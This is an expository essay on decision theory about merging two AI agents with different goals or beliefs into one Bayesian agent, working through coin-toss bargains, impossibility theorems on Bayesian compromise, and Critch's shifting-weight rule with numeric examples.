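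Preferring a public toss for any of these reasons is compatible with expected utility theory. None of them applies to the paperclip AI and the staple AI, since neither AI cares about procedure, the two goals are not tied under equal weights, and we can assume that the merged agent is unbiased. They still have a reason to use the coin, because one of them won't agree to merge without it.

Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. Accepting such an arbitrator can make sense before you know who will win, just as it made sense for the AIs to accept equal weights before they knew which goal was easier. This reason doesn't apply to the staple AI in the paperclip example, because it already knows that it will lose.

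### A married couple and a shared cake

Garrabrant's essay against the independence axiom treats a married couple as a single agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he would love, and they estimate an 80% chance that he will get it. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and, because Bob will probably do so well, to Atlanta if he doesn't.

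This violates the independence axiom. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers an 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the alternative to the same chance with Boston as the alternative. Garrabrant's rule produces this pattern by taking the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. With equal weights, it ranks options by the product of the two expected utilities, as Nash's solution does with fallbacks of zero. We can see the reversal with some illustrative numbers:

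| Option | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.235 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.192 |

The same rule selects a fair coin toss for the paperclip and staple AIs. Pursuing either goal for certain gives a product of 0, because one AI gets nothing. A fair toss gives 0.475 × 0.45, or about 0.214, and no biased coin gives a higher product.

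One objection is that someone could exploit the couple. After they turn down the plan with Boston in it and the offer falls through, a stranger could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to switch because they are "updateless", meaning that they keep following the plan that was best before the news arrived. Bob accepts Atlanta because he had a good chance of California.

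Some readers thought that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximise a weighted sum if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate. He had chosen a large decision because a side payment would probably not make up for it.

A Bayesian couple could follow the same plan without any side payments. Suppose they settled their weights after hearing about the job, giving Alice 0.64 and Bob 0.36. California then scores about 0.49, Atlanta 0.46 and Boston 0.42. They go to California if they can and to Atlanta if they can't, and they strictly prefer this at every stage. They look non-Bayesian only when this is compared with a situation in which the job never came up and they agreed on Boston. There they would have been bargaining over different prospects, and could reasonably have chosen different weights.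 The example therefore doesn't show that a couple who bargain once need to violate the axiom afterwards.

Ngo made a broader case against Bayesian mergers in 2025. He imagined two agents who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into a Bayesian agent with a weighted-sum utility function, it will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it. Ngo considered both outcomes unsatisfactory, because the agent who got no cake would reject the first, and the tiniest incentive could sway an indifferent merged agent.

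In the original version of the essay, Ngo accepted that the two agents could toss a coin between the first two options, but objected that this would lock in one side's priority indefinitely. When he later rewrote the passage, he added that a group that prefers the toss is not maximising expected utility, and that the loser has a strong incentive to break the agreement. The underlying problem, he wrote there, is that after the merger no mechanism protects each side's interests separately, which is dangerous if the parties couldn't foresee every decision.

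One commenter replied that an agent with truly linear utility would be happy to get slightly more than twice as much cake in half of all possible worlds and nothing in the rest. So the agents could build an indifferent maximiser that gives the cake to whoever is easier to bake for, which is the same idea as pursuing the easier of two goals. Ngo accepted the point, but thought the solution would fail quickly if the bargaining were even slightly less than ideal.

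Another commenter argued, much as *Complete Class* does, that for any efficient outcome, some ordinary maximiser will deliver it, though a coin toss may be needed to choose the maximiser. Ngo answered that letting one spouse make every decision in a marriage might be efficient in theory, but the other spouse would not trust them with that much power. Countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for a similar reason.

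Ngo therefore prefers what he calls coalitional agents, which are groups whose decision procedure makes honesty and keeping to the rules each member's best strategy. The simplest example is one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. We think the commenters are right about the idealised merger, in which the parties know each other's goals and can bind themselves. Ngo's stronger points, about what happens when they can't, are reasons to distrust a merged agent, Bayesian or not, and don't require an agent that values a coin toss for its own sake.

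### Tossing the coin again

An agent that does value the toss must eventually stop tossing. Suppose the merged agent ranks its options by the product of the two AIs' expected utilities. It tosses a fair coin, and the result is paperclips. The agent can now make paperclips, with a product of 0, or toss again, with a product of about 0.214. If it considers only the options still open to it, it tosses again. It will reason the same way after every toss, so it will never make anything.

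The same problem can occur without a coin. If one goal has a 0.9 chance of success and the other 0.6, the efficient policy is to find out which is easier and pursue it. But once the agent learns that paperclips are easier, making them gives a product of 0, while a coin toss gives the AIs chances of 0.45 and 0.3, so an agent that reapplies its rule will toss a coin. Before the agent learns which goal is easier, each AI therefore expects 0.375 instead of 0.45, because the agent will ignore the chance that the staple AI had before the news.

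Machina (1989) argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that such an agent should still take into account the risks it has already run, including good or bad outcomes that could have happened but didn't. On this view, the staple AI has already had its half chance, and losing doesn't entitle it to another. The agent must therefore remember how it reached its present situation, whereas a Bayesian agent with fixed weights only needs to know what can still happen.

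Bradley and Stefánsson give a similar answer in terms of chances. Suppose the agent tosses again if paperclips win but accepts the result if staples win. Staples then have a ¾ chance of winning overall, and paperclips have a ¼ chance. In our example, the AIs' expected utilities would be about 0.24 and 0.675. Their product is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.214 from a single toss, so an agent that judges the whole plan will accept the first result.

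This argument doesn't rule out tossing again after either result. If the agent tosses twice and only the last toss counts, each side still has an even chance, so the agent would be indifferent between one toss and two. If tossing had even a slight disadvantage, the agent would prefer to toss once. A plan to keep tossing forever is bad because neither goal would ever be reached.

The agent might also fail to keep to its plan. An agent that expects to ignore the coin's result may as well not toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that if a fair chance has value in itself, people keep that benefit even when they lose, and the decision maker would destroy it by ignoring the result. Keeping to the plan is then the best choice after the toss as well as before it. This reply depends on chances having value in themselves, and the paperclip and staple AIs don't value them that way.

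The philosopher John Broome defended a different approach, describing the outcomes more finely. "Paperclips after a fair toss" and "paperclips without a toss" become separate outcomes, and an agent can value the first more. It can then prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility, because the toss no longer leads to the same outcomes as a direct choice. This approach is similar to the fix for lemonade on hot and cold days and has the same drawback. The agent would have to rank impossible combinations, such as choosing paperclips directly and getting "paperclips after a fair toss".

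For the merged agent, this approach amounts to adding a fairness bonus to an equal-weight score. A bonus of 0.05 raises the toss from 0.4625 to 0.5125, above the 0.475 for choosing paperclips directly. But if staples win the toss, the agent gets 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 for making them, which is less than the 0.5125 it would get for a second toss if that also counted as fair. The description must therefore treat a second toss as unfair, for the reason Bradley and Stefánsson give.

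The bonus must also be above 0.0125, or the agent won't toss the coin in the original example. If it is above 0.075, the agent will also toss when one goal has a 0.9 chance and the other 0.6, and both AIs will expect less in advance. Neither AI wants fairness for its own sake, so the bonus is useful only for getting the coin tossed. They can get the same 0.475 and 0.45 by tossing it before they build the agent.

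## Checking whether a standard Bayesian compromise exists when beliefs differ

In Dai's other example, the two AIs have different priors, and tossing a coin beforehand does not make the merger work. The AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of a dollar at 2 utils. Each is 90% confident that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. The disagreement comes from their priors, not from private evidence, so they can't resolve it by sharing what they know.

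If the AIs don't merge, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils. Dai compares this with a merged agent that averages their priors and gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying a guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, which is less than the dollar is worth elsewhere, so the merged agent keeps both dollars. Each AI expects only 2 utils from merging, so it refuses.

The 0.45 figure assumes that each AI gives the other's guess no chance. If each gave it all of the remaining 10%, the average would rise to 0.5 and a guess would be worth 1.5 utils, but the merged agent still wouldn't try either guess.

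### What each AI has to care about

Dai's example also depends on an assumption that he doesn't state. Each AI must care only about its own dollar and about what it wins with its own guess. Suppose instead that both AIs value every dollar and the contents of the safe in the same way, no matter who holds them. Their expectations are then as follows:

| Guesses tried | First AI expects | Second AI expects |
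|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Only the first AI's | 4.7 | 2 |
| Only the second AI's | 2 | 4.7 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

Without a merger, the AIs will try both guesses, because each thinks that spending its own dollar gains 2.7 utils and loses 2, whatever the other does. Each believes that the other is wasting a dollar. The merged agent with averaged priors tries neither guess, which gives each AI 4 utils instead of 2.7, so both would prefer to merge. The safe is an obstacle to merging only if the AIs have different goals as well as different beliefs.

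### Looking for another merged agent

The AIs that care only about their own dollars and prizes can design a merged agent with any prior and any utility function, so the failure of the averaged agent doesn't rule out a standard Bayesian compromise.

Both AIs have preferences over lotteries with known chances. For example, neither would pay a dollar for a 50% chance of the contents, because that chance is worth only 1.5 utils. If the merged agent respects all agreements of this kind, then by Harsanyi's theorem its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Giving one AI more weight scales the value of its dollar and its prize equally, so the merged agent will try a guess only if it thinks the guess is more than two thirds likely to be right. Since at most one guess is right, it can't think this of both, so it will try at most one.

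Without a merger, the two AIs expect a total of 5.4 utils, each by its own beliefs. If the merged agent tries one guess, the total is 2.7 + 2 = 4.7. If it tries neither, the total is 4. Either way, at least one AI expects less than its fallback without a merger. Tossing a coin to decide whose prior to use gives each AI an expected 2.35 utils, which is also below its fallback. The coin toss that solved the paperclip example fails here because it divides the gains from a merger without raising the total.

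The AIs could get around this argument by giving the merged agent a utility function that neither of them has. Suppose it uses the averaged prior but values the contents at 5 utils instead of 3. A guess is now worth 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 utils to it, so it tries both guesses, and each AI expects the same 2.7 as before. This agent is Bayesian, but it will pay a dollar for a known 50% chance of the contents, which both AIs consider a bad deal. That may not matter if the safe is the only decision it ever makes.

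Dai's example also gives the AIs no reason to merge, since an agent that tries both guesses gives them what they would get on their own. His July proposal adds a reason, which is that merging saves the resources they would use to bargain and enforce contracts. If the saving is worth 0.1 utils to each AI, a merged agent that tries both guesses gives each of them 2.8. A standard agent that respects their agreements about known chances can give them at most 4.9 in total, which is less than the total of 5.4 they expect without merging. With this addition, we think the safe example supports Dai's claim much better than the paperclip example does.

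### The theorem of 1989

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found that the difficulty is general. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), they asked when two Bayesian agents have a Bayesian compromise, which is a third set of preferences that fits the expected utility formula and keeps every preference the two agents share. They assumed that:

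- the agents have different probabilities;
- the agents have different utility functions, even after adjusting for scale;
- there is at least one pair of lotteries that both agents rank in the same strict order.

Whether a compromise exists depends on what counts as a shared preference. The weak Pareto condition requires the compromise to prefer one option to another whenever both agents strictly prefer it. Only autocratic compromises, which copy one agent's beliefs and values exactly, satisfy this condition. No compromise satisfies the strong Pareto condition, which also requires the compromise to prefer an option that one agent strictly prefers when the other agent is indifferent.

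Their example has two agents, Dick and Jane, one uncertain event and three prizes. To make it concrete, let the event be rain tomorrow, and let the prizes be a car, a bicycle and nothing. Dick and Jane both like the car best and nothing least, so we can set the car's utility to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0 for both of them. They still disagree about two numbers:

| | Probability of rain (P) | Utility of the bicycle (U) |
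|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Any Bayesian compromise has a value of P and a value of U, so we can draw it as a point on a chart. The preferences Dick and Jane share limit where that point can be. Both would rather have a 31% chance of the car than a ticket that wins the car if it rains, so the compromise can't put the chance of rain above 0.31. The same argument works for 30.1%, 30.01% and so on, so P is at most 0.3. Similar comparisons show that P is at least 0.1 and that U is between 0.1 and 0.4. The compromise must therefore lie in a rectangle with Dick and Jane at opposite corners.

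The midpoint of the box, with P = 0.2 and U = 0.25, looks like a fair compromise. But consider these two raffle tickets:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 80% chance of the bicycle | 4% chance of the car |
| Blue ticket | 21% chance of the car | 20% chance of the bicycle |

For Dick, the red ticket is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.044. Working out the other values in the same way gives:

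| | Red ticket | Blue ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Jane | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Midpoint | 0.072 | 0.082 |

Dick and Jane both prefer the red ticket, but the midpoint agent picks the blue one.

We can rule out every other point inside the box by changing the chances of winning the car. Let the red ticket give a chance of 0.05 − c in dry weather, and let the blue ticket give a chance of 0.2 + c in the rain. (In the table, c is 0.01.) An agent then prefers the red ticket exactly when

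(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) > c.

For Dick the left-hand side is (−0.1)(−0.15) = 0.015, and for Jane it is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, so both prefer the red ticket whenever c is below 0.015. A compromise must agree with them for every such c, however close to 0.015, so its product must be at least 0.015. The midpoint fails because its product is 0. In the box, P is at most 0.1 away from 0.2 and U is at most 0.15 away from 0.25, so the product reaches 0.015 only at the two corners that represent Dick and Jane.

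### Why averaging fails

A ticket that wins the bicycle if it rains and nothing otherwise is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to Dick and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to Jane, an average of 0.065. The midpoint agent values it at only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, because Jane is both more confident of rain and fonder of bicycles, and averaging beliefs and values separately loses this connection. The midpoint agent's figure includes the two crossed parts of Dai's July rule, which are Dick's fondness for bicycles multiplied by Jane's probability of rain (0.03) and Jane's fondness multiplied by Dick's probability (0.04). Both are below 0.065, so they lower the figure.

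Unequal weights don't help. The argument with the ruler, which didn't require shared beliefs, shows that an efficient compromise must maximise a weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities. Let Jane's weight be w and Dick's 1 − w. Three tickets then determine everything we need:

- A ticket for the car if it rains must be worth 0.1 + 0.2w, so this is the compromise's P.
- The bicycle for certain must be worth 0.1 + 0.3w, so this is its U.
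- A ticket for the bicycle if it rains must be worth 0.01 + 0.11w.

A Bayesian agent values the last ticket at P × U, which is 0.01 + 0.05w + 0.06w². This equals 0.01 + 0.11w only if 0.06w(1 − w) = 0, so w must be 0 or 1, which gives all the weight to one person.

The 0.06 is the difference between Dick's and Jane's beliefs (0.2) multiplied by the difference between their values (0.3). If either difference were zero, any weight would work. If both are small, the midpoint agent misvalues the ticket only slightly. For example, two agents whose beliefs about rain differ by 0.02 and whose values for the bicycle differ by 0.03 have no exact compromise either, but the error at equal weights is only 0.00015.

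Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a proof along these lines for any finite number of states. He starts with options that have the same outcome in every state, which show that the compromise's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. He then changes the outcome in one state at a time. For two agents with sufficiently different utility functions, the result is a pair of equations that must be true of every state:

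a·(P − P(Dick)) = 0 and b·(P − P(Jane)) = 0,

where a and b are the two agents' weights and P is the compromise's probability for that state. If neither weight is zero, the compromise shares its beliefs with both Dick and Jane, which is impossible because they disagree. So one weight must be zero.

The strong Pareto condition rules out even a copy of Dick. The copy is indifferent between the bicycle and a 10% chance of the car, but Jane prefers the bicycle, so the condition requires the merged agent to prefer it too. An agent that follows Dick's preferences and uses Jane's only to break ties satisfies the strong condition, but it violates the continuity axiom, because no gain for Jane can outweigh even the slightest loss for Dick. Jane would also have little reason to sign an agreement that considers her interests only when Dick is indifferent.

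### Pairs of agents that do have a compromise

The theorem doesn't apply to agents with the same beliefs, who can use the weighted-sum rule, or to agents with the same values. If Dick and Jane both give the bicycle a utility of 0.4 but disagree about rain, a weighted average of their priors produces exactly the same ranking as a weighted average of their expected utilities. This is why the merged agent with averaged priors was acceptable when both AIs at the safe placed the same values on all the dollars and the contents.

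Short summaries can easily omit these exceptions. For example, Dietrich (2021) writes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that when beliefs differ, no expected-utility preferences for the group satisfy the Pareto principle. For a group of two, this is true only if the principle is in its strong form and the two agents' values also differ.

Agents with directly opposed values are another exception. If every gain for Dick is an equal loss for Jane, they rank all lotteries in opposite orders, but they may still agree to bet against each other. Suppose Dick puts the chance of rain at 60% and Jane puts it at 40%. Both like a bet in which Dick gains 1 util if it rains and loses 1 util if it doesn't, because Dick expects to gain 0.2 and Jane expects him to lose 0.2. An agent with Dick's values that puts the chance of rain at 70% preserves every preference they share, although neither thinks rain is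 that likely. It values any bet at 1.5 times Dick's expected gain plus 0.5 times Jane's, which is positive whenever both expected gains are.

This exception is of little use for a merger. Jane is unlikely to hand her resources to an agent that has Dick's goals and is even more confident than he is. Most opponents also share some interests. The paperclip AI and the staple AI, for example, both want to avoid a ruinous war, so their values are not directly opposed.

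A third person can also make a compromise possible. Suppose Sally joins Dick and Jane. She puts the chance of rain at 0.05 and the utility of the bicycle at 0.55. With equal weights, the averages are P = 0.15 and U = 0.35. The average value of a ticket for the bicycle if it rains is (0.01 + 0.12 + 0.0275) / 3 = 0.0525, which is exactly 0.15 × 0.35. An agent with these averages therefore keeps every preference that all three share, even under the strong Pareto condition. Sally thinks rain is unlikely but values the bicycle highly, which cancels the correlation between beliefs and utilities that prevented a compromise between Dick and Jane. No two of the three could have compromised without making one of them a dictator.

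Exceptions like Sally's occur only when the agents' priors and utility functions are related in particular ways. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) excludes them by requiring "affine independence". For priors, this roughly means that no agent's prior is a weighted combination of the others' priors, with negative weights allowed. Three people's forecasts for a single event with two outcomes never meet this condition, because any two different forecasts can be combined to give the third. With many states and many prizes, three people who think independently will usually meet it, and a compromise like the one with Sally is then impossible.

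### One pair or a general procedure

Economists had proved related results before 1989. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, looked for a procedure that turns the members' beliefs and values into beliefs and values for the group. They required that:

- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values;
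- the group adopts any belief that all the members share;
- the resulting decisions are always Pareto-efficient.

They proved that any such procedure takes the group's beliefs from a single member.

This result is about procedures that must work for many different groups. Two agents planning a merger only need an agent that suits the two of them, and they can design it by looking at their beliefs and values together. For instance, Jane might accept Dick's forecast for rain in return for more weight on bicycles. Hylland and Zeckhauser's assumptions exclude this kind of trade, so their theorem doesn't show whether a particular pair could find a compromise that way. The 1989 theorem does show this for every pair that meets its three conditions, and it makes no assumption about how the compromise comes about.

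The economist Peter Hammond examined the problem in 1981 for a planner choosing policies for a whole economy. The planner could judge a policy by everybody's expected utility, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Or the planner could work out how good the policy would be for society in each state and then apply a single probability distribution to the states. Hammond found that the two methods generally conflict when people hold different beliefs. His result is about criteria for social policy in general, so it doesn't determine which pairs of agents can merge.

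Mongin's 1995 theorem, like that of Seidenfeld and his colleagues, concerns one fixed set of agents. It uses Savage's axioms and covers groups of any size, subject to technical conditions that rule out cases such as Sally's. Under the weaker Pareto conditions the group must copy one member, and under the strong Pareto condition there is no solution. For two agents, Mongin shows that the technical conditions hold whenever their probabilities differ and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor opposite.

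He describes an insurer who consults a panel of experts before launching a new policy. The insurer knows how the experts rank the possible policies but not what probabilities they use. It seems reasonable for the insurer to respect every ranking on which the experts agree, and to be as coherent as they are. If the experts differ enough, the insurer can satisfy both requirements only by adopting one expert's preferences.

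Relaxing the assumptions of these theorems can allow a compromise, but each relaxation has its own drawback. The merged agent could have incomplete preferences. It could also have utilities that depend on the state of the world, although Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that compromises remain rare if one can still separate each agent's probabilities from its utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead weaken the Pareto condition.

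### Why the agents may merge anyway

Two agents with different beliefs and values may, like Ada and Ben with their cautious manager, accept a standard merger that wastes gains. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose that without a merger, Dick expects 0.035 and Jane expects 0.110, and that a merger would let them buy either the red or the blue ticket. The midpoint agent buys the blue one, which raises Dick's expectation to 0.039 and Jane's to 0.119.

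If Dick and Jane know in advance that these are the only two tickets, they can do better with another standard agent. For example, an agent with P = 0.11 and U = 0.115 has a product of (−0.09)(−0.135), or about 0.012. This is more than 0.01, so it buys the red ticket. It isn't a compromise in the theorem's sense, because it would go against both of them on some other pairs of tickets, but that matters only if the merged agent might come across such tickets. The theorem requires agreement on every conceivable choice. This is more reasonable for a merger that is meant to last, since the parties can't foresee all the choices their agent will make.

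The parties' losses also vary in size. In the family of red and blue tickets, neither Dick nor Jane ever loses as much as 0.015 from the midpoint agent's mistakes, on a scale where the car is worth 1. At the safe, each AI loses 0.7 utils out of 2.7 from keeping both dollars.

Whether the AIs at the safe would refuse a standard merger depends on how many utils, s, each saves by merging. Assume again that the merged agent must respect their agreements about lotteries with known chances. A standard agent can then give them a total of at most 4.7 + 2s, and they expect a total of 5.4 without merging. If s is less than 0.35, at least one of them will refuse any given standard agent, while both would accept an agent that tries both guesses. If s is 0.5, they can toss a coin to decide whose prior the merged agent will use. Each AI then expects 2.85, more than the 2.7 it expects without merging, so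 both would accept this merger if nothing better were available. An agent that tried both guesses would give each of them 3.2.

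## Building an efficient merged agent when beliefs differ

Both AIs at the safe would accept a merged agent that tries both guesses. To build one, they need a decision rule that covers every situation it might meet, including observations that one AI expected and the other didn't. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and at Berkeley, derived such a rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He was thinking of nations that might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. Critch and Russell restated the result later that year, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tried the rule in a small simulated world in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

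Under this shifting-weight rule, the merged agent judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party's prior assigned to the agent's observations. A party that predicts well therefore gets more of what it wants, and the merged agent can't be efficient otherwise.

### Two models of one task

Critch describes the merged agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts over several steps in a world it can't fully see. It consists of:

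- the states the world might be in, which the agent doesn't see directly;
- the actions the agent can take;
- the observations it might make;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- the probability of each observation, given the state;
- a utility function;
- the number of steps.

In many versions of a POMDP, such as the one in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), the agent receives a reward at each step, and its utility is the sum of those rewards. Critch lets utility depend on the whole sequence of states, so a party can also care about how the sequence ends.

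In a merger, each party writes its own POMDP, which contains its beliefs and goals. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, observations and number of steps so that both parties can evaluate the same policies. They can differ in everything else, even in what states there are. Ada might explain a falling barometer by air pressure and Ben by the phase of the moon, but each can work out what to expect from the policy "harvest if the barometer falls".

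### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will see a cake and then divide it between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
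| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Alice's 27 is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0, and Bob's is the same with the colours reversed. The last policy is effectively a bet, which both prefer to splitting because each is confident of winning. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may have no other use for the answer, but whoever holds the stakes needs it to decide who gets the money.

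A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Let r be Alice's weight. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving Alice all of it scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob all of it scores 30(1 − r). There are three ranges:

- If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake whatever its colour.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake.
- If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

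At a weight of exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them by colour. If it split red cakes and gave green ones to Bob, Alice would expect 18 and Bob 29. Alice can expect at most 20 at this weight, and Bob at most 20 at a weight of 2/3. So every fixed weight leaves at least one of them with 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

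Giving the robot different beliefs wouldn't help. By the time it cuts the cake, it knows the colour and what each division is worth to both people, so it has nothing left to be uncertain about.

### One hidden coin

The derivation starts from the result of the ruler argument, which is that every efficient policy maximises

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

for some weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1. Here U1 is the first party's utility function and E1 is an expectation by the first party's beliefs. (The converse also holds, even for a weight of zero, if we call a policy efficient whenever no other policy is strictly better for both parties. Critch uses this definition.)

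This sum ranks whole policies, and a policy covers every possible sequence of actions and observations. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are already 1,024 observation sequences to plan for. An agent partway through a sequence needs a way to choose its next action without comparing all the policies again.

Critch therefore turns the sum into the expected utility of one imaginary decision problem. Suppose that before the agent starts, someone tosses a coin whose bias the agent knows and hides the result from it. With probability w1, the first party's beliefs and utility function are the correct ones, and with probability w2, the second party's are. A policy's expected utility is then w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2], so a policy is efficient exactly when it is the best policy for some bias of the coin.

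The hidden-coin problem is an ordinary POMDP in which the result of the toss is part of the hidden state. Planners often handle uncertainty about the world in a similar way. In *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025), for example, a decision maker gives each of several candidate models a prior probability and updates it as observations come in. Critch's construction is unusual because the coin also determines which goals are correct.

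The problem with the rule Dai proposed in July 2008 is that it averages the priors and the utility functions separately. An agent that follows it behaves as if two hidden coins had been flipped, one to decide whose beliefs are true and the other to decide whose goals count. The cases where the two results differ produce the crossed parts, such as Ada's goals judged by Ben's beliefs. Observations also change only the agent's beliefs about the first coin. After seeing a red cake, a robot following this rule would become fairly sure that Alice understands cakes, but if it weighted the two people's goals equally, it would still split the cake.

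### How the weights shift

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule to the hidden coin. Call the agent's history h, and suppose it consists of actions a and observations o. The probability that the coin favours the first party is now

w1·P1(o | do(a)) / [w1·P1(o | do(a)) + w2·P2(o | do(a))].

An optimal policy for a POMDP has a useful property, which the mathematician Richard Bellman described in the 1950s. After every history, it picks the action with the highest expected utility from then on, assuming that the agent also chooses optimally later. In the hidden-coin problem, an action's expected utility is an average of what the two parties expect from it, weighted by the coin's current probabilities. The denominator above is the same for every action, so we can drop it. After history h, the agent therefore chooses the action x that maximises

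w1·P1(o | do(a))·E1[U1 | h, x] + w2·P2(o | do(a))·E2[U2 | h, x].

The symbols mean the following:

- w1 and w2 are the starting weights. The parties agree on them before the merger and never change them.
- P1(o | do(a)) is the probability that the first party's prior gives to the observations so far, if the agent takes the actions it took. The "do" means that we treat those actions as given, so a party gains no weight by predicting what the agent will choose.
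- E1[U1 | h, x] is the utility that the first party expects, by its own beliefs updated on the history, if the agent takes action x now and follows its policy afterwards.

The value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, so we work out the last step first and work backwards. Critch proves that a policy is efficient exactly when it satisfies this condition at every step for some pair of starting weights. The same proof works for more than two parties.

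In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above the 2/3 threshold, and giving her the whole cake scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it for the same reason. The robot therefore carries out the bet, and each expects 27.

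Alice's starting weight can be anything between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 0.18 and 0.82, without changing the policy. The size of the disagreement matters more. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights from equal to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, and the robot would split the cake. Both would want this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

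If the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, leaving the weighted-sum rule of Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem's requirement of common beliefs is easy to overlook. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how writers on AI alignment use the theorem to justify serving people's aggregate preferences, and mentions the requirement in a footnote.

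The rule never pools the parties' beliefs. Suppose the robot has to store Bob's share overnight. Bob thinks the cellar is the best place, while Alice thinks it has mice. Even if Alice has been right about the colour of every cake so far, the robot will use the cellar unless what it has seen would change Bob's own mind. Alice gets more cake for predicting well, but her beliefs don't affect how the robot looks after Bob's share.

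### More than one cake

The agent has to keep track of everything it has observed, as adding a second cake shows. Suppose the robot divides one cake today and another tomorrow, and utilities from the two cakes add up. Alice thinks each cake has a 90% chance of being red, whatever the colour of the other. Bob thinks the same about green.

They could settle a separate bet each day, which would give each of them an expected 27 + 27 = 54. The shifting-weight rule treats today's cake in the same way but not tomorrow's:

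| Colours of the two cakes | Alice's weight after both | Second cake |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.988 | All to Alice |
| One of each | 0.5 | Split |
| Both green | 0.012 | All to Bob |

Alice thinks there is an 81% chance that both cakes are red and an 18% chance of one of each. She therefore expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 from the second cake, and Bob expects the same. Each now expects 54.9 in total. The improvement comes from the case with one cake of each colour. Alice and Bob agree on how likely that case is, so they have nothing to bet on, and two halves are worth more in total than one whole cake.

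With more cakes, the weights can become very unequal. Each additional red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine, so if there have been five more red cakes than green ones, the ratio is 59,049 to 1. In the long run, almost all the weight goes to Alice if her beliefs are less wrong than Bob's, even if both are badly mistaken. This would happen if 60% of all cakes were really red.

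### The safe and the raffle tickets

At the safe, the agent has to decide before it observes anything, so the weights are initially unchanged. With equal weights, keeping the first AI's dollar scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, and spending it on that AI's guess scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. The scores are the same for the second AI's dollar and guess, so the agent tries both guesses. Each AI expects 2.7 utils plus whatever it saves by merging.

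Averaging the priors halved the value of each guess but not the value of the dollar. A weight instead multiplies everything that matters to an AI, including the dollar, so weighting can't make a good deal for that AI look like a bad one. With any two positive weights, the agent would try both guesses.

The agent can do better still if it sees the result of the first guess before it pays for the second. Suppose each AI assigns the remaining 10% to the other's guess. If the first AI's guess opens the safe, the second AI will conclude that its own guess was wrong, and the agent will keep the second dollar. If the first guess fails, the second AI will be certain that its own guess is right, and the agent will try it. The second AI now expects 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9 utils, while the first still expects 2.7.

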